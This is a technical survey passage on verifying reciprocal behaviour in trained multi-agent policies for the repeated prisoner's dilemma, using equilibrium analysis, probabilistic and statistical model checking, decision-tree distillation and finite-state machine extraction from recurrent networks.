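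Two tit-for-tat players are not in a Nash equilibrium in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, each earns 30, but a player who defects only in the last round earns 32. No deviation gains more than 2 points, so the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses subgame-perfect ε-Nash equilibria for games without a fixed end, where it is an open problem whether exact equilibria always exist.

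Subgame perfection is a harder test for tit-for-tat. Suppose j defects by mistake in round 1. If both keep playing tit-for-tat, they alternate between cooperating and defecting, and i earns 25 points in the remaining nine rounds. If i instead overlooked the mistake and defected only in round 10, i would earn 29. The gain from not punishing is larger in longer games. With an unlimited number of rounds and a discount factor δ, tit-for-tat players have no incentive to defect first only if δ ≥ 2/3, and punishing a single defection is worthwhile only if δ ≤ 2/3. Both conditions hold only at δ = 2/3, where a player would gain by deviating after mutual defection, because continuing to defect is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 3, while cooperating once starts an alternation worth 5δ/(1 − δ²) = 6. The pair is therefore not subgame-perfect for any δ. Two grim-trigger players, who cooperate only while neither has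 defected, come closer to subgame perfection in the ten-round game, since neither can gain more than 2 points by deviating after any history.

PRISM-games, the model checker that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, can express a related query:

⟨⟨i : j⟩⟩ (NE, SW) max ≥ 60 (R[C≤10] + R[C≤10])

Here NE stands for Nash equilibrium, SW for social welfare (the sum of the players' payoffs), and R[C≤10] for a player's total reward over ten rounds. The query is true if the best subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players a combined reward of at least 60, which is what they would earn by cooperating in every round. It is false, because the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round, which gives a combined reward of 20. The query tests whether an equilibrium with a high enough reward exists, so it doesn't show whether two particular trained policies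 form one.

Cooperation can be part of an equilibrium over a fixed number of rounds if players can credibly threaten a punishment in the last round. Suppose each player can also "walk out", which makes both players lose 3 points whatever the other does. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of a single round, but so is mutual walking out, since neither player can avoid the loss alone. In a two-round game, the players can cooperate first, then defect together if both cooperated and walk out together otherwise. Each earns 3 + 1 = 4. Defecting in round 1 would earn 5 − 3 = 2, so neither player gains by it.

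Backward induction, a standard algorithm that works from the last round to the first, misses this equilibrium. The version that Yan and colleagues examine picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each point. In round 2 it always picks mutual defection, so no threat remains to deter defection in round 1, and the players defect there too, earning 2 each. Yan and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of social welfare can be arbitrarily large. An exact alternative optimizes over all histories at once, but the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Their compromise starts from some equilibrium and repeatedly re-optimizes the choices along one history, keeping the rest fixed. The total payoff never falls, but it may not reach the best value.

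### When everything is finite

If the game and every policy in it have finitely many states, a model checker can handle unbounded formulas and strategies that remember the whole history. ATL\*AS, a tool by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, does this for all of ATL\*, assuming every agent sees the full state. It turns the temporal part of a formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the model, and solves the resulting game between the group and everyone else.

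In tests, long formulas were a bigger obstacle than large models. For games that end, a version of the checker that lists states one by one took more than 27 hours on a model with almost 500,000 states. A version that represents whole sets of states as compact diagrams finished a model with over 3 million states in less than 1.5 hours. When the formula was a chain of goals ("reach p1, later p2, later p3"), run time grew exponentially from 12 goals onward, and at 19 goals no available program could build the automaton for the formula.

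Games that never end take longer to check. One test checks the property that each of several processes competing for a resource can ensure it never waits forever. A claim such as "after every defection, this player can eventually restore cooperation" has the same logical form. The table compares ATL\*AS with an earlier tool, MCMAS-SL[1G].

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
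| 2 | 9 | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21 s | 17 hours |

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modeled two defenders who share a budget and protect five servers from an attacker. The smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that a server is not compromised after ten steps ranged from 10 to 14, depending on the rule that sets how suspicious they become after each observation. An exact treatment of limited observation is undecidable, so the researchers approximated it with these rules and restricted which actions a defender may take at each level of suspicion. The guarantees therefore depend on those rules.

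Run times also depend on how one measures the size of a system. Two players' moves over the last ten rounds fit in 20 yes-or-no variables, but these describe about a million states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) compare how hard model checking is when the input lists every state and when it is a compact description. With full information, checking ATL takes polynomial time for a list of states but exponential time for a compact description. They focus on agents without memory that must act the same way in any two states they cannot tell apart, a condition missing from the neural framework above. They prove that checking ATL for such agents on compact descriptions is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with instant answers to problems in NEXP. This corrects an earlier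 result that placed the problem in NEXP itself. Checking strategy logic, which can express equilibria, is harder still, assuming some widely believed separations between complexity classes hold.

Finding a strategy is harder than checking a given one. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, look for strategies that are short lists of rules. Tit-for-tat fits this format, with one rule to defect if the other player just defected and another to cooperate otherwise. Even in this format, the number of candidates grows very quickly. With seven symbols for writing conditions, two actions and a limit of three symbols per strategy, the researchers' upper bound is already about 320 million. They therefore have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a strategy, and a model checker accepts it only if it works against everything the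 other agents can do. On their benchmark of 4,211 problems, with up to 50 states and groups of up to 11 agents, the system reached 92% accuracy.

For reciprocity, this approach is more useful for finding exploits than for ruling them out. An exploit that passes the check proves that an opponent can force an advantage against a policy. But the language model may miss an exploit, so proving that none exists requires an exhaustive search or a direct argument about the policy.

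## Probabilistic model checking of trained policies

Exhaustive search is feasible when a game has finitely many states and the agents reach few of them. Probabilistic model checking uses such a search to compute how likely a property is to hold, so it suits games with random events and policies that sample their actions. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the probability of moving from any state to any other is known. The resulting system is the *induced Markov chain*, and a model checker can analyze it the same way whether or not neural networks chose the actions.

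### Building the chain

The construction begins with the initial state of the game and adds other states only as play can reach them:

1. Take a state whose successors are still unknown.
2. Give each agent its observation of that state, run its network, and combine the agents' choices into one joint action.
3. Look up in the model of the game which states can follow that joint action, and with what probabilities. Add an arrow to each of them, labeled with its probability.
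4. Repeat until every state in the chain has its arrows.

Suppose two networks have both learned tit-for-tat, and each intended move goes wrong with probability 0.01. The state is the outcome of the latest round, with agent i's move first. Without mistakes, the construction would stop at CC, because the two networks never leave it. With mistakes, it reaches all four outcomes:

| Latest round | Intended moves | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
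|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or CC | C, C | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | D, C | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | C, D | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | D, D | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

The model checker can now compute the probability of any PCTL property. Suppose j has just defected by mistake, so the state is CD. The query P=?[¬CC U DD] asks for the probability that the players reach mutual defection before they return to mutual cooperation. Call it x. By symmetry, x is the same from DC, so

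x = 0.9802·x + 0.0099

which gives x = 0.5. The players alternate between CD and DC for about 50 rounds on average, and half the time they end up in mutual defection.

A larger chain gives one such equation per state. Checkers often solve these equations by repeated substitution, starting from 0 and stopping when the values barely change. In this example, stopping when the change falls below 10^−6 leaves an error of about 5 × 10^−5, and the error is larger in chains that settle more slowly. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that this stopping rule can produce arbitrarily wrong results. Newer algorithms avoid the problem.

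### Reachable states matter more than weights

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that builds the chain for a trained policy. The tool uses Storm, a probabilistic model checker, and queries the network once for each state it reaches. Bound propagation and MILP have to represent every layer of a network, but COOL-MC needs only the network's output, so the construction works for any policy that can be queried, including deep networks, decision trees and language models.

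*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025), first presented in 2023, extended the tool to several agents that take turns. A wrapper combines the agents' policies into one joint policy and, in each state, runs only the network of the agent whose turn it is. The largest test was the game Pokémon, in which two players' creatures fight until one runs out of hit points. The networks had layers of 256 units.

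| Pokémon model | States in the chain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Endgame, 5 hit points | 213 | 14 s |
| Endgame, 20 hit points | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Full battle | not finished | stopped after 24 hours |

Both endgames took about 0.06 seconds per state. At that rate, 24 hours is enough for about 1.4 million states, so the full battle probably has more. The complete model of the 20-point endgame, which includes every action the players could take, has about 31.5 million states and exhausted the computer's memory. The trained policies reach only about one in 4,700 of those states.

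Gross also checked a coin game with three agents. When agents take turns, adding a third doesn't complicate the construction, since each state still requires only one network's decision, but it may increase the number of states.

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) handles simultaneous moves, as in the prisoner's dilemma, by running each agent's network on its own observation and combining the agents' actions. In its factory-scheduling task, four agents each control one machine. The full model has 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The Markov chain for the trained agents has 11,629 states. Building and checking it took 2 hours and 21 minutes and gave a probability of 0.58 that the agents finish all jobs.

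The number of weights matters much less. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a policy that allocates a maintenance budget to three bridges and has about 800,000 weights in four layers of 512 units. In 51 seconds, the tool built a chain of 27,856 states and found a 3.55% chance that some bridge fails within 20 years. The trained policy therefore satisfies P≤0.05[F failed], but it is far from the safest, since the lowest chance of failure that any policy could achieve is 0.

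Sometimes a policy reduces the number of transitions much more than the number of states. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. With a trained policy, a million states remained but only 29 million transitions, few enough to check. Gross and colleagues' tool took 52 minutes to build the resulting Markov chain and less than four minutes to compute the answer.

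Since the tool controls what the network observes, it can also test the policy on false information. In the bridge study, Gross fixed the policy's observed position in its four-year budget cycle and rebuilt the chain for each of the four positions. The probability of running out of money ranged from 1.4 × 10^−7 to 4.9 × 10^−6, so the policy uses its position in the cycle. The same test could show whether a policy that observes the round number defects when that number is set to the last round.

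These tools require policies without memory, although the state of a repeated game can include the last few rounds. Checking a recurrent policy would require adding its hidden values to the state. If those values never repeat, as in the network with the drifting hidden unit, every round creates a new state and the construction never finishes.

### Leaving an opponent free

Results from the chain apply only to the agents it models. If i always cooperates and j plays tit-for-tat without mistakes, the chain never leaves CC, so the probability that j exploits i is 0. But an opponent that always defects would exploit i in every round.

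To cover all opponents, one can again leave j's moves free. The two-player game then reduces to a *Markov decision process* for j, as *Adversarial Policies* (2019) notes for attackers trained against a fixed network. In such a process, one player chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. A model checker can compute the highest and lowest probability of a property over all of that player's policies, as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a fixed number of rounds, it works backward:

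V(s, t + 1) = max over j's actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a)·V(s′, t)

Here V(s, t) is the highest probability that j can achieve from state s with t rounds left. At t = 0 it is 1 if the property already holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability. Against the unconditional cooperator, the highest probability of exploitation is 1.

The same calculation works for payoffs. If the fixed policy remembers k rounds, the states are the possible outcomes of the last k rounds, and according to *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019), j can play its best response by remembering only those k rounds. Against tit-for-tat, two states are enough, one for each of tit-for-tat's possible next moves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* solves this case for a player who values the next round at 0.6 times the current one. This is below the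 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to deter defection, so the best response is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. This response would not appear in a chain containing two copies of tit-for-tat, which always cooperate with each other.

COOL-MC already supports part of this approach. Gross and colleagues use *permissive policies*, which allow several actions in one state, to model a taxi that knows its fuel level only roughly. The tool then builds a decision process instead of a chain and reports best- and worst-case probabilities. Giving j a permissive policy that always allows every action would cover all opponents. It would also enlarge the model, which would have to include every state that some opponent could bring about.

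### Most likely actions and sampled actions

The turn-based tool accepts policies that choose at random, but it replaces each random choice with the most likely action, which can change the result. For example, if a policy cooperates with probability 0.999 in every round against a constant cooperator, the tool would treat it as always cooperating and report that it defects with probability 0. The actual policy defects at least once in 100 rounds with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095.

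Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, removed this restriction. Their method follows every action that has a positive probability, then weights each arrow by the probability that the policy takes the action:

P(s, s′) = Σ over actions a of π(a | s)·p(s′ | s, a)

If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to position B with probability 0.2, the transition to B has probability 0.06 plus whatever the other actions contribute.

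They compared the two methods on three games. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. The probability of ever being hit was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled actions. The property has no time limit, so even a small risk at each step can add up to certainty, and the result doesn't show how soon the player is hit. In the other two games, the methods agreed: a chicken crossed a road safely with probability 0.7, and an agent on a grid collided with an obstacle within 100 steps with probability 0.84. Using the most likely action may therefore be harmless or completely misleading, and it is impossible to tell which from the resulting chain alone.

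The more accurate method takes longer. For Crazy Climber, the time rose from 146 to 1,313 seconds and the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960, which is the size of the full model. In the other two games, the sampled chain also had as many states as the full model. A softmax gives every action some probability, so a policy that samples from one can reach every state that any policy can reach, and building only the reachable states no longer saves much.

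One could restore part of it by ignoring very unlikely actions and adding their probability to the error. If the ignored actions have a total probability of at most 10^−6 in each round, the answer for 100 rounds is off by at most 10^−4. This error is small enough to check a probability against a threshold of 0.1, but not to show that the policy never defects.

### Thresholds for niceness and retaliation

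For policies that sample, "never defects first" has to become "defects first with probability at most p". The formula needs an atom b_j that is true if j has defected in an earlier round. A first defection is then a round in which d_i is true and b_j is false, and

P≤0.1[F≤100 (d_i ∧ ¬b_j)]

limits its probability to 0.1 over 100 rounds. If j is free, the highest probability over all opponents has to meet the limit.

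Consider a policy that imitates tit-for-tat imperfectly. It defects with probability 0.001 in the first round and after the opponent has cooperated, and with probability 0.95 after the opponent has defected. It needs to know only the opponent's latest move, so the decision process is tiny. Backward calculation gives these probabilities:

| Event | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Worst case over all opponents |
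|---|---|---|---|
| Policy defects first within 100 rounds | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Policy retaliates in the round after a given defection | no defections | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Policy retaliates within two rounds of a given defection | no defections | 0.9975 | 0.95005 |
| Policy retaliates after every defection in rounds 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For niceness, the worst opponent is again the one that always cooperates.

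The third row shows why testing a retaliatory policy only against always-defect isn't enough. If the policy fails to retaliate at once, it does so in the next round with probability 0.95 against an opponent that keeps defecting, but only 0.001 against one that defects once and then cooperates. The extra round therefore adds almost nothing to the guarantee, although a test against always-defect would suggest that it closes most of the gap.

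For a per-defection threshold such as P≥0.95[X d_i], the checker only has to find the lowest probability that i defects among the reachable states in which j has just defected. To have a 0.95 probability of retaliating against all ten defections in the last row, the policy would have to retaliate with a probability of about 0.995 each time.

The threshold for niceness depends on the length of the game. To keep the chance of defecting first below 1% over 100 rounds, the policy's probability of defecting must be about 0.0001 or less per round. With a softmax over two scores, the score for cooperating must then exceed the score for defecting by at least 9.21, compared with 6.91 for a probability of 0.001. Bound propagation can prove such a margin for a set of inputs. If the set includes every input that can arise before the opponent defects, the 1% limit follows without building a Markov chain.

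Games without a fixed end need a different approach, since a policy with any constant chance of defecting will eventually defect against a constant cooperator. One can build the end of the game into the model instead. If the game continues after each round with probability 0.99, it lasts 100 rounds on average, and the policy in the table defects first before it ends with probability

0.001/(1 − 0.999·0.99) ≈ 0.091

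The formula then needs no limit on the number of rounds, and the players can't tell which round is the last.

### Estimating probabilities from sampled games

When the chain is too large to build, one can use *statistical model checking*, which plays many games, counts how often the property holds, and computes a confidence interval for the probability that it holds. Budde and colleagues call such a method sound at 95% confidence if, whatever the true probability is, at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain that probability. A sound proof method, by contrast, never proves a false property.

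A bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 gives a sufficient number of games. To be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most α of being wrong, one needs

k ≥ ln(2/α)/(2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is 18,445 games. For ε = 0.001 it is about 1.8 million. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or weights, and the simulation only needs to store the current state. Sampling could therefore give an estimate for the full Pokémon battle, and it also works for recurrent policies. But for the policy above, a short calculation with a chain gives the value 0.095, while sampling 18,445 games only narrows it to an interval of width 0.02.

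The textbook confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its estimated standard error, is unreliable when violations are rare. If no violation occurs in 1,000 games, the estimate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval contains only 0. For a policy that violates the property in one game out of 10,000, this happens about 90% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true value. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, instead runs from 0 to 0.37%, so it includes the true value.

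Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools use unsound confidence intervals or need more samples than necessary. Stopping as soon as an interval is narrow enough can also be unsound, because the width depends on the results so far. A tester should fix the number of games in advance or use a method designed for early stopping.

As with the chain, each estimate from sampling applies only to the opponent that played the games, but one can sample opponents as well. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, represent each strategy by a 32-bit number. A hash function combines this number with the current state to pick an action, so the simulator doesn't have to store a table of moves. The method can examine many strategies in models with billions of states, but it may miss the worst one. For niceness,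 it can show that some opponent provokes a first defection with at least a certain probability, but it can't rule out that another opponent does so more often. An opponent that remembers three rounds has 2^64 possible tables of moves, and 32-bit numbers can represent at most one in 4.3 billion of them.

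## Checking a simpler rule instead of the network

Sampled games give only estimates, and exact methods can run out of time when the network or the game is large. Another option is to prove properties of something simpler than the network. Distillation fits a small model, such as a decision tree, to a trained network's decisions. Extraction recovers a finite-state machine from a recurrent network's hidden states. Designers can also write the rule for reciprocating by hand and use networks only to carry it out. After distillation or extraction, a proof applies to the network only as far as the network behaves like the simpler model.

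### Distilling drone policies into decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input that ends at a leaf, which gives an action. A model checker can work with a tree directly because each test is a condition on the state of the game.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tested this on groups of three, five and seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to reach three targets. Each drone can stay or move in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 messages to the drones within range. The method has four stages:

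1. Run the trained networks for 1,000 episodes and record 100,000 decisions.
2. Describe each situation by up to 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and fit one tree per drone.
3. Translate the trees into a Markov chain for the model checker PRISM.
4. Check 18 properties written in PCTL, the logic of probabilities over time.

For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 decisions not used to fit them. Trees that saw only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2% agreement. When the networks exchanged lists of real numbers instead of one of 128 codes, agreement fell to about 85%.

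The five-drone model satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five safety properties. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results for six properties:

| Property | Required | Model built from the trees | Networks in sampled episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
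| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| They reach at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| They reach all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| They capture a target together | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety properties at the top differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the last two differ by about 4.

A joint model of five drones would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal modeled two drones at a time and added up the collision probabilities of all pairs. There are 10 pairs among five drones and 21 among seven. Every collision involves some pair, so this sum, called a union bound, is never below the probability that any collision happens. With three drones, where a joint model was still feasible, the sum was 0.12% and the joint model gave 0.10%.

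The union bound is valid only if the probability for each pair is correct. The other drones influence a pair through their messages and positions, which the model replaces with random processes estimated from another 1,000 episodes. Farooq and Iqbal estimate an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or up to 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They write that the total would still be well below the 1% limit, but adding 1.68 points to the 0.41% computed for seven drones gives about 2.1%.

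### Why the result does not transfer by proof

PRISM's results are exact for the model, but only samples link the model to the networks. The trees disagree with the networks on about 2% of decisions. At each leaf, the model also replaces the tree's action with a random different one at the tree's error rate for that leaf on held-out data, which averages 6%. Farooq and Iqbal say that they verify an abstraction and do not claim provably conservative bounds.

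The agreement rate between the tree and the network gives a worst-case bound. Their games are identical until they choose different actions. If they disagree on a share ε of decisions, the probability of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most H·ε, so the network's probability of a bad event is at most the tree's probability plus H·ε. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, this adds 4.2 to the probability, so the bound is uninformative, as the paper acknowledges. To keep collisions provably below 1%, agreement would have to be at least 99.9965%, even if a single tree made all the decisions.

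The best evidence about the networks is therefore the 10,000 sampled episodes, which would be equally good evidence without the trees. The trees add a readable model that one can check again for different starting positions.

Farooq and Iqbal also found that only 7% of the disagreements happened within two cells of another drone, which may explain why the collision estimate was so close. Another 68% happened where at least three drones were in communication range. Average agreement was thus a poor guide to any single property, and an even worse one for reciprocity.

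### Agreement on the punishing response

A single disagreement between the rule and the network can break a strict property such as niceness. If disagreements were independent, a rule that agreed with the network on 97.9% of steps would have about a 12% chance of agreeing on 100 steps in a row, since 0.979^100 ≈ 0.12. Real disagreements cluster, and in a social dilemma they are likely to do so in the rounds after a defection.

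Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat, and the recorded games are against partners who defect in 0.1% of rounds. Only about 100 of 100,000 recorded decisions follow a defection. A tree with a single leaf, "cooperate", agrees with the network 99.9% of the time, better than any of the drone trees, but it never retaliates. The opposite error, where the tree retaliates and the network doesn't, is more dangerous. If the network fails to punish a defection after some rare pattern of moves, a small tree may leave out that exception and always defect after a defection. The tree would pass every check for retaliation, but an opponent could still exploit the network.

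It would help to record games against opponents that defect often, and to report agreement separately for rounds that follow a defection. Random actions at the leaves can also make the model defect when the network would not. If the leaf for unbroken cooperation matched the network in 99.9% of samples, the model would have a 9.5% chance of defecting first within 100 rounds, even if the network itself never defected.

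A verifier can sometimes prove that a tree matches its network. When each of the tree's tests compares a single network input with a fixed number, each leaf covers a box of inputs. A verifier based on bound propagation or MILP can then check whether the network chooses the leaf's action everywhere in the box. If every leaf passes, the tree and the network are the same policy, and everything proved about the tree holds for the network. The drone trees would need about 1,800 checks each, one per leaf. But their tests use derived features such as squared distances, so their leaves generally don't cover boxes of network inputs, and agreement of 97.9% means that some leaves would fail.

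The alternative is to deploy the tree itself, which removes the transfer problem but may perform worse. In the drone model, the trees reached all three targets 43.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

### Extracting a finite machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network that plays tit-for-tat needs to remember only one bit, however many hidden units it has. Extraction tries to recover that small machine:

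1. Run the network on many sequences of moves and record the hidden vector after each move.
2. Sort the vectors into groups, and treat each group as a state.
3. For each state, note the network's action and which state follows each possible move.
4. Merge states that no later sequence of moves can distinguish.

The graph checks for finite-memory strategies then apply to the result.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simple version in which every distinct hidden vector starts as its own state. This is exact if the vectors eventually repeat, because the list of states is then complete. If they don't repeat, one has to group similar vectors. The oldest way is to divide the range of each hidden unit into intervals. With 32 units and only two intervals each, this gives about 4.3 billion groups, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent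 Reinforcement Learning* criticizes extraction methods for this exponential growth. Clustering avoids it but requires choosing the number of clusters.

The one-unit policy from the discussion of invariants shows what can go wrong. Its hidden value is h(t) = ReLU(0.5·h(t−1) + x(t)), and it defects when h exceeds 0.65. Suppose the reading x is exactly 0 after the opponent cooperates and 1 after the opponent defects. Sorting the hidden values by action gives two groups, "cooperating" (h up to 0.65) and "punishing" (h above 0.65). A defection by the opponent always leads to the punishing group, but a cooperation can lead from the punishing group to either group. If h = 1, it falls to 0.5 and the policy cooperates, while if h = 1.5, it falls to 0.75 and the policy keeps punishing.

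According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), methods that sample sequences at random settle such conflicts by majority. Here the majority depends on how often the opponent defects in the sample. If the opponent defects in half of all rounds, 52% of the punishing values remain in the punishing group after a cooperation, and the extracted machine is grim trigger. If it defects in a tenth of rounds, 89% return to the cooperating group, and the extracted machine is tit-for-tat. Neither machine matches the network, which punishes a single defection once but, after two defections in a row, cooperates again only after the opponent has cooperated twice.

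An exact machine needs groups in which *every* hidden value leads to the same next group. Eight intervals are enough for this policy:

| State | Hidden value | Action | Next state after a cooperation | Next state after a defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.4 | C | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | C | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.65 | C | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.65 to 0.8 | D | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8 to 1.2 | D | 2 | 7 |
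| 6 | 1.2 to 1.3 | D | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 1.3 to 1.6 | D | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.6 to 2 | D | 5 | 8 |

Each interval includes its upper end. For example, after a cooperation, any hidden value above 1.2 and up to 1.3 falls to one above 0.6 and up to 0.65, so state 6 always leads to state 3. Although the hidden state can take infinitely many values, the policy behaves exactly like this machine in games of any length, and no two of the machine's states can be merged. Checking a proposed machine this way takes one step of the network per state and move, which is a task for the one-step verifiers.

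One can also keep the two coarse groups and draw both arrows wherever there is a conflict. Every course of play the network can produce is then a path in the graph, so any property that holds on every path also holds for the network. The two-group graph is enough to prove that the policy is nice and retaliatory, but not that it is forgiving, because one arrow leads from the punishing group back to itself after a cooperation.

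### Extraction in practice

In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998), Taiji and Ikegami trained a small recurrent network in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that played tit-for-tat. When they gave the trained network every possible sequence of eight moves and plotted its outputs, the plot reproduced tit-for-tat's transition diagram. The method also worked for tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and needs one more state.

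In their experiment the network predicted the opponent's next move. The player chose its moves by searching ten rounds ahead with this prediction, so it cooperated with tit-for-tat and alternated between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-two-tats. A proof that the extracted machine is nice would therefore apply to the player's model of its opponent, not to how the player itself behaves. When two such players met, each starting with a model of the other as tit-for-tat, cooperation soon broke down, and after 210 rounds both defected permanently.

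Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, build the grouping into the network. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the recorded hidden vectors. The units in its middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. They insert this autoencoder into the path that carries the hidden state from one step to the next, and a second one into the path for observations. If the modified network performs worse, they train it further to match the original's action probabilities.

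In tasks where the correct machine was known, this procedure recovered it in 22 of 26 settings. A policy for the video game Pong shrank to three states and ten kinds of observation without losing a point. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best extracted machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The network does this, but the machine doesn't, so the game times out. This situation is rare in the recorded games, so the autoencoders reconstruct it poorly, even though Koul and colleagues added random actions to make the recordings more varied. Extraction could also lose a punishing response that an agent needs only once in a thousand rounds.

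Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, search deliberately for rare cases. They use L\*, an algorithm that builds a machine from the network's outputs on chosen sequences and from counterexamples to its earlier proposals. To find counterexamples, they compare the proposed machine with a coarse grouping of the network's hidden states, which begins as a single group. Where the two disagree, they run the network itself, so every counterexample they find is real. If the machine is wrong, they have a counterexample, and if the grouping is too coarse, they split a group. The method found misclassified sequences even for networks that had scored 100% on their training and test data. Weiss and colleagues point out that the machine and the network may still differ when the search ends without a disagreement.

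No method can close this gap for every network. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that comparing a recurrent network with a finite-state machine is undecidable, as is comparing two recurrent networks.

One can also use the extracted machine as the policy. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extract a finite controller and check it, together with a finite model of the environment, against a temporal-logic specification. If the check fails, they use the diagnostic information to give the controller more memory or retrain the network where it went wrong. The proof covers the controller, so the guarantee holds only if the controller runs in place of the network. The same applies to *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model)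 POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose controllers match the network's decisions as closely as possible on sampled play.

### A hand-written rule that switches between learned policies

In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designers write the reciprocal rule themselves, so nobody has to recover it from a network. Lerer and Peysakhovich train a cooperative pair of policies, which they use to define defection, and a defecting pair, in which each policy maximizes its own reward.

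The agent starts in a cooperative phase. After each of the partner's actions it computes a debit d, the partner's expected gain over the cooperative action. If d is positive, the agent plays its defecting policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the punishment reduces the partner's payoff by more than α·d, where α is a constant greater than 1.

Let d\* be the largest debit that any single action can produce in any state, and let δ be the value of a reward in the next step relative to the same reward now. The theorem assumes that in every state, the partner's expected reward under mutual cooperation exceeds its expected reward under mutual defection by more than d\*/δ. A fully informed partner then does best by cooperating whenever the agent is in its cooperative phase and defecting whenever the agent is in its punishing phase. Two players who start by cooperating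 therefore cooperate forever.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single defection gains 2, so d\* = 2. Permanent cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ) more than permanent defection. The condition 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ holds when δ > 1/2. This is essentially the threshold for grim trigger, and it is lower than the threshold of 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

The proof uses the fact that if no single deviation benefits the partner, no sequence of deviations does either. During a punishment, the agent ignores what the partner does, so the partner's best reply is to defect. During cooperation, a deviation gains the partner at most d\*, and a long enough punishment makes it lose more than that. The punishment starts one step after the deviation, so the partner's loss, measured from the start of the punishment, must exceed d/δ. The rule as stated requires only α > 1, which may not be enough. With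 δ = 0.6 and α = 1.2, the agent would punish a defection that gains 2 for two rounds, but the partner would lose only 1.92, measured at the time of the deviation. If α were at least 1/δ, the agent would punish for at least three rounds, and the partner would lose more than it gained.

The theorem assumes that:

- The agent has exact cooperative and defecting policies and exact expected rewards, without noise.
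- Any two cooperative policies work together and divide the total reward in the same way, so the players never have to agree on *how* to cooperate.
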